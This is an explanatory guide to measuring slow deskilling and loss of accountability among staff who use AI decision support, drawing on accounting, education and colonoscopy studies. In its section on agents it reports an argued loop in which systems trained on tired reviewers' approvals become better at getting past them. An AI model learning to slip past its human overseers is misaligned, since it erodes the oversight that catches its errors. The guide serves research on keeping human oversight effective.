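# How to detect a slow decline in an institution's decisions after it adopts AI

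## What a slow decline is and why incident reports miss it

Many organisations now give their staff AI decision support, meaning a system that provides a score, flag, recommendation or draft while a person remains formally responsible for the decision. A loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, a radiologist sees a marked region on a scan, and a judge sees a risk score before a bail hearing. If such a system fails badly, somebody usually notices. It is harder to notice when the system works well but the people around it slowly get worse at their part of the job. Over months or years they check less and know less, though no single decision looks wrong. Researchers in accounting, aviation and medicine have studied parts of this problem, mostly under the names deskilling, skill erosion and complacency.

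A small but clear example comes from an office with no AI in today's sense. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the firm had used a specialised program to account for its fixed assets, the things a company owns for years and gradually writes down in value. This work is difficult in Finland because the depreciation in a company's books can differ from the depreciation in its tax return, and the differences accumulate unless someone reconciles them. An accountant entered an asset's details, and the program did the reconciling, producing the correct amounts for both purposes and a completed tax form.

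In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that did much less. The accountants then found that they did not know how to do the calculations. They had not even known that some of the steps existed, so they could not list what the new system needed to do. The new package lacked the function that allocated depreciation differences to the assets, which had been dropped as a "luxury feature". When the balance sheet eventually stopped adding up, the accountants worked out that nobody had made those allocations for two years.

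Nothing had pointed to a problem while the old program was in use. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports, and when tax officials asked about an odd case, the answer was usually in the output. The program even had a built-in guide to its logic, which the accountants rarely opened.

Some of the evidence is weak. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only three had worked with both systems. The study relied on what those three remembered, and nobody had tested the accountants before or after. The software also followed fixed rules and did the whole calculation, whereas most AI decision support only advises. The case therefore doesn't show how common such losses are or how fast they happen, but it is a reason not to treat years without complaints as proof that staff still understand the work.

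### What declines, and what only looks like decline

Decision quality here means how often decisions are right on the facts and rules, whether they were properly reasoned, and whether someone can answer for them. Most organisations measure only how often decisions are right. Hollowing is a slow loss of the human judgment, deliberation or accountability behind decisions that still look normal from outside.

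Judgment is the ability to get a case right, which includes noticing when a recommendation is wrong. Its most direct sign is how well people do the task with the AI switched off or hidden. Deliberation is the weighing of evidence and alternatives before the decision. When deliberation is lost, the written reasons start to repeat the AI's output and stop mentioning facts particular to the case. Accountability means that an identifiable person can explain the decision, answer questions about it and correct it. A sign of its loss is an official who can only point to the score when an applicant asks for the reason.

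An organisation can lose one of these and keep the others. A skilled judge with too many cases may stop deliberating, and a committee may deliberate at length after its members have lost the knowledge they need. The Finnish accountants had a gap in judgment, which also left a gap in accountability that nobody had noticed. They were still answerable for filings they could not have reconstructed.

Three other things can pass for hollowing. A single failure has a date, and an investigator can usually find the step that went wrong. Decay of the AI model is a problem with the machine: the world moves away from the data on which its developers trained it, and its recommendations get worse while the staff stay as good as they were. To separate the two, score the recommendations on their own against the correct answers. If they hold steady while unassisted performance falls, the people have changed.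 (Both can happen at once, which is the dangerous combination, because the staff who might have noticed the model decaying have stopped looking.)

Deliberate delegation is harder to classify. An organisation may decide openly that a machine will do a task from now on, accept that staff will forget how, and name someone to answer for the results. That is not a slow decline. The Finnish firm is a borderline case. It bought the software to take over the calculation, but there is no sign that anyone decided the firm should lose the ability to tell whether the calculation was right. One test is to ask for the record of the decision to let a skill go. If nobody can find one, the organisation probably lost the skill without deciding to.

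### How it happens

A slow decline usually starts with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Even diligent reviewers can develop it. Suppose the system is right 97 times in 100. A reviewer who checks every case thoroughly will find nothing to correct on most days and will fall behind colleagues who check less, so the reviewer's attention drifts to work where it makes a difference. One of the Finnish accountants, asked about the program's built-in guide, said, "I did not really need to think about such things."

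People who check less get less practice, and lack of practice leads to deskilling, the loss of an ability a person once had. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returns to the accounting case and describes this process as a loop. Reliance on the software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what the system is doing, to keeping up their own competence and to whether the output makes sense. Their skill erodes, which makes them rely on the software even more. The researchers checked this model with professional accountants, but they developed it from the same case, so it is more useful as an explanation of the first finding than as confirmation of it. According to the 2018 study, the skills most at risk are the peripheral ones, which people use rarely even in normal times, and this matters when choosing what to test. Studies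 of colonoscopy have looked for a similar loss in doctors who had grown used to working with AI.

Comparing each employee with his or her own past will miss beginners who never learned the skill. One of the two accountants in the Finnish study, for example, had never done fixed-asset work before the program arrived, so she had no skill to lose. How much AI harms beginners seems to depend on the tool. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reviews a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Practice scores rose 48% among students with an unrestricted chatbot, but on an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. A second group used a tutor designed to make them work through the problem. Their practice scores rose 127%, with no harm to their exam results. Tsipursky also cites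 a workplace study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI help. Students are not caseworkers, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that AI always harms beginners' learning.

An institution can also stop collecting information. For example, a benefits officer might stop telephoning applicants' employers because the new risk score doesn't use their answers, and the institution might later remove the box for those answers from the form. Then even an excellent reviewer will find nothing in the file that contradicts the score, so better reviewers won't fix the problem. Strictly speaking, this is no longer automation bias, because there is no other available information to ignore.

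The institution then cuts staff, because a system that seems good enough makes reviewers look expensive, and the remaining reviewers have less time per case. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, add that replacing people also stops employees from passing know-how to their successors. Time pressure may do damage by itself. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, describes a model from the *Academy of Management Review* in which managers who use generative AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually weaken the judgment that experience would have given them, while managers who must explain and defend their decisions may see the opposite effect. The model is theoretical and has no data behind it yet, but it gives a plausible reason why the same software could weaken judgment in one department and not in another.

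### Why the numbers stay good

A weakened reviewer causes a recorded incident only if the AI is wrong, the reviewer misses the error, the decision does visible harm, and somebody traces the harm back and records it. Most errors are never recorded because at least one of the later steps doesn't happen.

An imaginary office decides 10,000 cases a year with an AI that gets 3% of them, or 300, wrong. At first, reviewers miss 40% of those errors, which lets 120 wrong decisions through. If one in fifty of these becomes a recorded incident, the office logs an average of 2.4 incidents a year. If the reviewers get much worse and miss 80% of the errors, wrong decisions double to 240 and the expected number of incidents rises to 4.8. A manager who sees five incidents in a year has only weak evidence of a decline, because an office whose reviewers had not declined would log five or more about one year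 in ten by chance.

Output measures can also miss a slow decline, because a careful reviewer and a careless one produce the same decision whenever the AI is right and both accept its recommendation. Their decisions differ only when the AI is wrong, and those cases are a small part of any average. If the AI is improving, accuracy can rise even while the error-catch rate (the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the human reviewer corrects) falls. Speed and backlog figures tend to look better as reviewers check less, because checking takes time.

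Some errors never enter the statistics because an institution sees the outcomes of only some of its decisions, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid a loan. If a reviewer approves wrong refusals without proper scrutiny, the default rate barely changes. Changes in case mix, the make-up of the cases arriving in a period, can also hide a decline, because easier cases lead to fewer errors.

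Asking the staff is not a reliable substitute. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry may be justified, but it does not measure a loss. The Finnish accountants were quite relaxed while the gap in their knowledge lasted, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) warn that workers and managers may both fail to recognise the erosion.

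The loss becomes visible when the result depends on the reviewer's own ability. An organisation can test this with a seeded error, a known wrong recommendation placed among real or test cases to see whether reviewers notice it. It can also order a blind re-decision, in which a qualified person decides the same case again without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The Finnish firm accidentally ran such a test when it took the software away.

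### Whether lost skill matters if the AI is better

Perhaps none of this is a problem, since people have given up many skills to machines and mostly do not miss them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting and manual gear-shifting, and accept that keeping up an obsolete skill uses time that could go into learning a useful one. A stronger objection is that if the AI decides better than the staff, staff who defer to it more often are improving the decisions, and a monitoring programme that pushes them to intervene will do harm.

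The premise is often true. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a case by asking questions and ordering tests in sequence. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The cases were simulated, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish patient outcomes. A hospital would also normally send the hardest cases to specialists. Still, gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points are very large, and tradition is not a good enough reason to prefer a generalist's unaided judgment on such cases.

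So whether a fall in skill does harm depends on the situation, much of which the averages leave out.

We can't tell from these percentages whether the physicians and the AI fail on the same cases. Suppose both worked through the same hundred hard cases, and the physicians got 36 right and the AI 83. If the AI also solved all 36 cases that the physicians got right, their judgment adds nothing. But if those 36 include all 17 that the AI got wrong, a physician who knew exactly when to make an override (a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation) could bring the pair to 100. The relevant quantity is human value added, which is the result of the final human decision minus the result that following the AI's recommendation would have given. If it is zero or negative and likely to stay that way, the loss of human judgment does not reduce accuracy.

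That may not last, because the AI can become unavailable or change. In the Finnish case, management replaced software that still worked. The danger is obvious when people have to take over within minutes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite aviation research that identifies pilots' eroded skills as a key reason for crashes after automatic systems failed. Accountants have more time to recover. The Finnish accountants copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, compared their new calculations with historical data in the old interface, took courses at the chamber of commerce and paid the software's vendor for advice on the hardest cases. Their recovery supports the objection, but each remedy worked because the knowledge still existed somewhere. If a whole profession stops practising at the same time, there may be nobody left to hire who has that knowledge.

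An institution has reason to keep some experts even where the AI is reliably better today, because someone has to judge whether the next version is an improvement, settle disputed cases and teach the people who will do this work in twenty years.

The law can require a competent person however accurate the machine is. In the Finnish case, misconduct in tax reporting could mean extra tax for the company and, at the extreme, prison for the accountant. The EU AI Act makes effective human oversight a main safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act's requirements, which include staying alert to automation bias, interpreting outputs and being able to override them. If the named person can no longer do these things, the organisation does not comply with the law, even when every decision is right.

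If none of these conditions applies, it is sensible to record the delegation and stop worrying about the skill. Where the line falls will differ between workplaces. The University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), an article on the same accounting case, concludes that there is no universal answer, because professional skills change with time, industry and place. The firm's accounting manager valued the know-how his staff had regained, but he also thought margins in his business were too thin for anything but more automation.

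### Two arguments that the damage runs deeper

Mitchell and colleagues write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user approves one request after another and stops paying close attention. The user also stops doing the underlying work and loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed.

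Parts of this are empirical. The paper cites studies in which people took fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and one in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Weaker evidence includes developers' own accounts of losing focus and an early study of brain connectivity during essay writing. That such effects lead to a lasting decline in people who oversee agents is an inference. The paper also infers what it calls a potential loop, in which tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to approve, developers train the system on those approvals, and the system becomes better at getting past tired reviewers.

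The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. That seems reasonable, but whether people adapt has to be measured, and the paper has no measurements of the same overseers over several years.

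Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, go much further and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that these systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short, and isolate people from one another. The second claim is the most relevant to hollowing. They think an institution stays legitimate because people inside and outside it can see, debate and change its rules, and that people can't debate a rule once it is hidden in software. In their example, an insurer's AI filter rejects medical bills, and the patient finds out that care now costs more but probably never finds out whether there was a good reason.

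The evidence for the essay's observable claims is fairly modest. For the loss of critical thinking, Hartzog and Silbey rely on a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting in less effort. For the damage to working relationships, they cite a study of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague, half of whom came to see that colleague as less capable. Both studies describe what people said about themselves or each other. The essay also claims that institutions will decay wherever AI is used as designed, however good the safeguards. That is a strong theoretical claim, and a few well-measured organisations that had used AI for years and lost nothing would count heavily against it.

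In his reply to the essay, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman focuses on the question of what institutions that use AI should be compared with. Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare them with ideal institutions, full of open deliberation and shared purpose. Real ones were often slow, careless or opaque before AI, as Hartzog and Silbey partly concede. The same question applies to a single office. If its caseworkers were already copying their reasons from a template ten years ago, the copied reasons in this year's files are not evidence that the AI changed anything.

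## Setting a baseline and a comparison group

An office needs a record from before it adopted AI to find out whether its caseworkers were already copying their reasons ten years ago. Even a good record can't show whether the AI caused a decline, because decisions can also get worse after harder cases, a hiring freeze or a new law. The office therefore also needs to estimate what would have happened without the AI, usually by following comparable people who don't have it.

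### What to record before the AI arrives

Blind re-decisions are the most useful data to collect. The office draws closed cases at random and removes the decision, the reasons and the decision-maker's name. A qualified colleague then decides each case again, using the rules in force at the time and only the facts available then. The share of original decisions that match the new ones is the baseline for accuracy. The draw has to be random because appealed or escalated cases are unusual. Keeping some of these files and mixing them, unlabelled, into later batches is also worthwhile. The original decisions on these files are fixed, so if re-deciders start to match them less often, their standards have changed.

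Showing re-deciders the original decision saves time, because reviewing is quicker than deciding, but it can also sway their judgment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that warns clinicians of possible errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. In the study, which OpenAI funded, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. But they saw the diagnosis and treatment they were judging, and a plausible diagnosis could have swayed them much as an AI recommendation can sway a clinician.

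Re-deciders can also be wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment was the reference. At least part of the sample should therefore go to two re-deciders, with a third person resolving their disagreements.

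The other records are easier to collect. The office should log working time per case separately for each type of case, because an overall average changes with the mix of cases. It should save the full written reasons for a random sample, and count appeals, their results, and the decisions that people could have appealed. It should also record who did the work and under what rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting the task, the staff's skills and authority, and the procedures around them.

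If the software is ready before the launch, the office can run it in what Korom and colleagues call shadow mode, in which the AI processes each case and logs its output without showing it to staff. Comparing the logged recommendations with the staff's unassisted decisions gives a baseline for human value added.

A single measurement can't show whether decisions were already getting worse. A year of quarterly samples would show the trend and some of the seasonal variation. The forms should stay the same throughout, though this can be difficult. At Penda, the structured field for the patient's main complaint went missing from the records about a week before the study ended, and the researchers had to drop the later visits from their analysis of history-taking.

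### Noise audits, and why growing agreement is ambiguous

In a noise audit, several people decide the same cases independently and the organisation measures how much their decisions differ. Nobody has to know the right answers. In a blog post on the method, Collins calculates noise for each pair of people by dividing the difference between their answers by the average of the two. If one sets a price of $200 and the other $400, the difference is $200 and the average is $300, so the pair's score is about 67%. The case's score is the average over all pairs. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of pairs who agree is used instead.

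An audit can reveal far more disagreement than managers expect. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, an audit at an insurer found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote the book *Noise*, asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. An office that runs its first audit after adopting AI could easily blame the AI for disagreement that was already there. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* recommends asking managers beforehand how much disagreement they expect, getting them to commit to accepting the results, and keeping participants apart while they decide.

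Agreement between reviewers often rises after adoption. This may mean that they are judging better, or only that they are following the same recommendation. Suppose two reviewers each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If training raises both to 95%, they agree on 90.5%. But if they copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, they agree on every case and are no more accurate than before.

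Real studies show mixtures of the two. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 physicians read 750 images with and without AI. With AI, agreement among the physicians rose from 0.26 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also caught 88.5% of abnormal findings instead of 54.2%, with fewer false alarms. But they followed the AI 70% of the time when it missed a finding and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. Decisions were therefore much better with AI, but more of the remaining errors were the AI's, shared across physicians. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

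Radiologists looking for fractures in children with brittle bones seem to have kept more independence. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, their agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI, but most of them contradicted it in 86 instances and were right in 76 of those. Agreement doesn't always rise with AI. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), it was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it, and the radiologists' scores hardly changed.

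Blind re-decision can distinguish between the explanations. If final decisions match the blind answers more often than they did at baseline, the decisions have improved. If colleagues agree more but their decisions don't match the blind answers more often, they are probably following the same recommendation. In the invented example, if the blind answers were all correct, the match would rise to 95% for the trained reviewers and stay at 80% for the copyists. Better decisions don't prove that the people have improved, though. To test that, the office would need to repeat the noise audit with the AI hidden and compare the result with the audit from before adoption.

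### If the AI is already in use

An institution can recover much of its baseline from its archives. People made every decision without AI before adoption, so having reviewers decide old cases again, without seeing the original decisions, shows how well people did then. This works best if the old files are mixed with recent ones and stripped of dates and other clues, so that reviewers don't know which period a case comes from. The archives may also contain appeals, timestamps and written reasons. The institution can also run its current AI on old files to see what it would have recommended, though the AI will look better than it is if its developers trained it on those files.

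Some information about past decisions can't be recovered. Unless two people decided the same case at the time, nobody can reconstruct how much colleagues agreed. If a caseworker learned something important in a phone call and didn't write it down, the old decision will look wrong to someone re-deciding the case from the file alone. Staff who have used the AI for years may now share its tendencies, so retired staff, or people from an office that never adopted it, are better candidates for re-deciding old cases.

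### Choosing a comparison

Turning the AI on or off for randomly chosen days is the strongest way to measure its current effect on decisions, because the same people handle similar cases with and without it. Colonoscopy researchers have used a version that alternates days with and without AI. The office loses the AI's help on the off days, and its staff have to maintain two procedures. Fewer than half the days can be off days, but the result will be less precise.

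This design assumes that using the AI on Monday doesn't change how someone works without it on Tuesday. That assumption is probably false when the concern is a slow decline. Using AI can make people's later work without it worse or better. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI and then lost it solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% for people who had never had it. But *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports that people who trained with AI on a cancer-diagnosis task later reached 71.0% accuracy without it, compared with 67.8% for those who trained alone.

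People may also behave differently because they have the AI only part of the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore the score, and we would then learn little from the trial about a court that used it every day.

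Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate how far the results of a trial with intermittent AI use can differ from the effects of constant use. In one of their models, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it, whether it is right or wrong. For example, constant use might eventually add 20 percentage points to their agreement, while a trial with the AI on half the time adds only 10. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so the trial understates the benefit of constant use by 8 points. Of the 274 randomised trials of such tools that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

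If staff lose skill, their results on AI-off days fall and the gap between on and off days widens, so the AI appears more valuable every year. A better way to detect decline is to track off-day results over time against the pre-adoption baseline. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) similarly proposes measuring workers' skill with tasks set aside for them to do without AI.

Staff also have to accept working without AI on some days. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly determined whether software developers could use AI on each task they submitted. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that the results were unreliable. Caseworkers have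 less choice, but they can still postpone a difficult case until a day when AI is allowed. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the office should randomly assign each case to the AI or non-AI group when it arrives and count it in that group whatever happens later.

A permanent group working without AI avoids most of the carry-over problem, and may well be the better choice for detecting a slow decline. The office randomly assigns people, rather than days, to work with or without AI and follows both groups for years. Each year it can briefly switch off the AI and give both groups the same cases. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference in performance the skilling effect, meaning how people perform when they lose the AI after long use, minus how they would have performed had they never used it. A negative value is deskilling. Their stepped double wedge design includes some people who always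 have the AI, some who never do, and others who start or stop at staggered dates. It can separate the effect of first use from the effect of habit, but in their simulation with moderate growth in automation bias, it needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the AI's average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation.

The permanent group has to stay comparable to the staff who use AI and free of AI's influence. Ambitious staff may leave the group, and colleagues with the AI may pass on what they learn. At Penda, half the clinicians in each clinic had the tool, and the researchers had to exclude 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups. That study lasted 11 weeks, and keeping groups apart for five years would be much harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising whole teams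 where people influence one another, and fixing the AI's version during a study. Both recommendations make sense for a short trial. An office can hardly refuse updates for five years, but it can at least log their dates.

Staff in a comparison group may use AI even without the official tool. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of participants in the no-AI group of an online experiment used AI anyway, based on traces of chatbot text and sudden jumps in word count after someone had left the page. Comparison staff may also have relied on AI at university or in an earlier job. If a third of the comparison group use chatbots on their own, and this harms their decisions as much as the official tool harms the other group's, a true decline of 3 points will look like a decline of 2. The office should ask about such use, check where it lawfully can,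 and test both groups before the launch. If the comparison group also declines, the archive baseline may be the only remaining evidence of what people could do before.

Organisations often introduce AI office by office, though they rarely want to keep it from anyone permanently. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in offices that haven't adopted the AI from the change in offices that have. Suppose blind re-decisions show that the share of correct decisions fell from 88% to 84% in the adopting offices and from 87% to 86% in the others. The estimated effect of the AI is a drop of 3 percentage points, which is the 4-point drop in the adopting offices minus the 1-point drop in the others.

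The offices can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that the gap between them would have stayed constant without the AI. This assumption is called parallel trends (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). It fails if the adopting offices were chosen because they were struggling, or if they alone received a new kind of case. Past data can cast doubt on the assumption but can't prove it. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), it can be partly tested when adopters start at different times, but not when they all start at once. The easiest protection is to assign the adoption dates at random. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that the standard estimate is then unbiased for a certain weighted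 average of the effects.

That average can still mislead when the harm builds up slowly. Suppose one office adopts AI in 2024 and loses a point of accuracy every year, and a second adopts in 2026 and loses a point in its first year. If the analyst uses the first office as the comparison for the second, the effect appears to be zero because both lost a point that year. Economists call this a forbidden comparison. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) describes the remedy of splitting the rollout into simple before-and-after comparisons of two groups at a time. Each comparison should be between new adopters and offices that don't have the AI yet. No such offices remain once the last one adopts, so an 18-month rollout can't reveal damage that takes three years to appear, unless a few offices go without the AI.

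Simple before-and-after comparisons are common because they need no second group, but they assume that nothing else affecting the decisions changed. In the best-known example, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published criticisms of the study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that it covered only 19 doctors. Such a result is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish that AI caused the fall.

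### Whether it is fair to withhold the AI

All these designs except the simple before-and-after comparison keep the AI from somebody for a time. This is fairly easy to defend while nobody knows whether the AI helps. At Penda, the ethics committee did not require extra consent, because the rollout was going to happen in phases anyway, no patient received less than the usual care, and the data were routine. Withholding the AI becomes harder to defend as evidence of a benefit builds up. Penda's AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although the difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better could have been due to chance. Keeping such a tool from a permanent group for years would need a strong reason, and the organisation should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

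One problem with shadow mode is that the log may contain an urgent warning that the clinician never saw. An organisation could agree in advance which warnings are too serious to hide. Alternatively, it could have the person record a decision first, then show them the AI's recommendation before the decision takes effect. The initial decision measures unassisted performance, and the patient or applicant still benefits from the AI. However, people may try less hard if they know a second opinion is coming, so this method probably understates what they could do alone.

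### How many cases it takes

Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose an office wants to detect a fall from 88% to 85% correct by re-deciding separate random samples from before and after adoption. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of cases needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.88 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.88 − 0.85)² ≈ 2,030.

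The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. At 20 minutes a case, the two periods together take about 1,350 hours, or 36 working weeks for one person. Detecting a fall of 8 points, from 88% to 80%, would take only about 330 cases per period. The guidelines for AI trials set a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of cases per period from 2,030 to about 3,450.

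Difference-in-differences needs more cases because all four percentages contain random error. To detect an effect of 3 points with figures like those in the invented example, the office needs about 4,100 cases in each of the four cells, or 16,500 in total. With only 500 per cell, the 95% interval around the estimate of minus 3 would run from about minus 9 to plus 3, which is consistent with either serious harm or a modest benefit.

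More cases are needed if the people re-deciding them also make mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated to the original ones, a true fall in accuracy from 88% to 85% shows up as a fall in matches from 80.4% to 78.0%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 4,500 cases per period instead of 2,030. Direct tests of whether people can spot errors also need many cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct items. Such a test is precise only to about 0.8 on the paper's scale of detection ability, while the decline in its example is 0.37 per period, so the paper recommends more cases, repeated tests or pooling across teams.

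These calculations treat every case as independent, but cases from the same office share a manager, a backlog and a local way of doing things. If two offices adopt AI and two don't, one new manager could produce a difference of 3 points, and re-deciding another 10,000 files from the same four offices would not fix that. The institution would do better to spend the money re-deciding fewer files from more offices.

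## Testing what people can still do without the AI: evidence from medicine

Much of the workplace evidence on what people can still do without AI comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals already kept the records needed to measure it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video, so the hospital can easily turn it off.

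### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

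Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate.

In the same later period, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the 734 examinations in which they had the AI. That is 2.9 points above the 22.4% they achieved without it in that period, but 3.1 points below the 28.4% they achieved before they had any AI. The AI therefore looks helpful when only the later period is considered, and harmful when the comparison is with the earlier one. Neither gap is precise. A rough calculation from the counts gives each a 95% interval from about 1.5 points in the opposite direction to about 7.5 points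 in the observed direction.

Some trials use control groups of doctors who use AI in their other examinations. If that use makes them worse without AI, the control group no longer represents ordinary care, and the trial overstates the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If AI use elsewhere had lowered the rate in every control group by 6 points, the real gain over ordinary care would be 2 points instead of 8. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such an effect may explain part of the reported benefit. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the control doctors had used AI. She is right, and the check seems worth doing. Future trials could avoid the problem by also reporting how the same doctors performed before any of them had the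 AI.

### How much of the fall was due to the AI

The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. The workload may have risen less than the number of examinations, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people from the waiting list. The study included only diagnostic examinations, so some of the increase probably replaced uncounted screening work.

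The suspension creates a different problem, because people from a waiting list may differ from the earlier patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for both, but not for differences they hadn't recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped show whether the doctors were rushing. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients were assigned at random to an examination without AI.

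The fall was also very uneven. The later figures in this table follow from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues published for each centre.

| Centre | Found an adenoma before AI | Found an adenoma after AI, without using it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
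| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell most, which regression to the mean would produce, because a centre that had a lucky three months will usually do less well in the next three. But luck alone should have lifted the two low centres a little, and they fell too. The result's dependence on one centre is harder to dismiss. Without Centre 3, the fall is from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the 95% interval just includes no change. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women so much more, so a few doctors with unusually good early results may account for much of the average fall.

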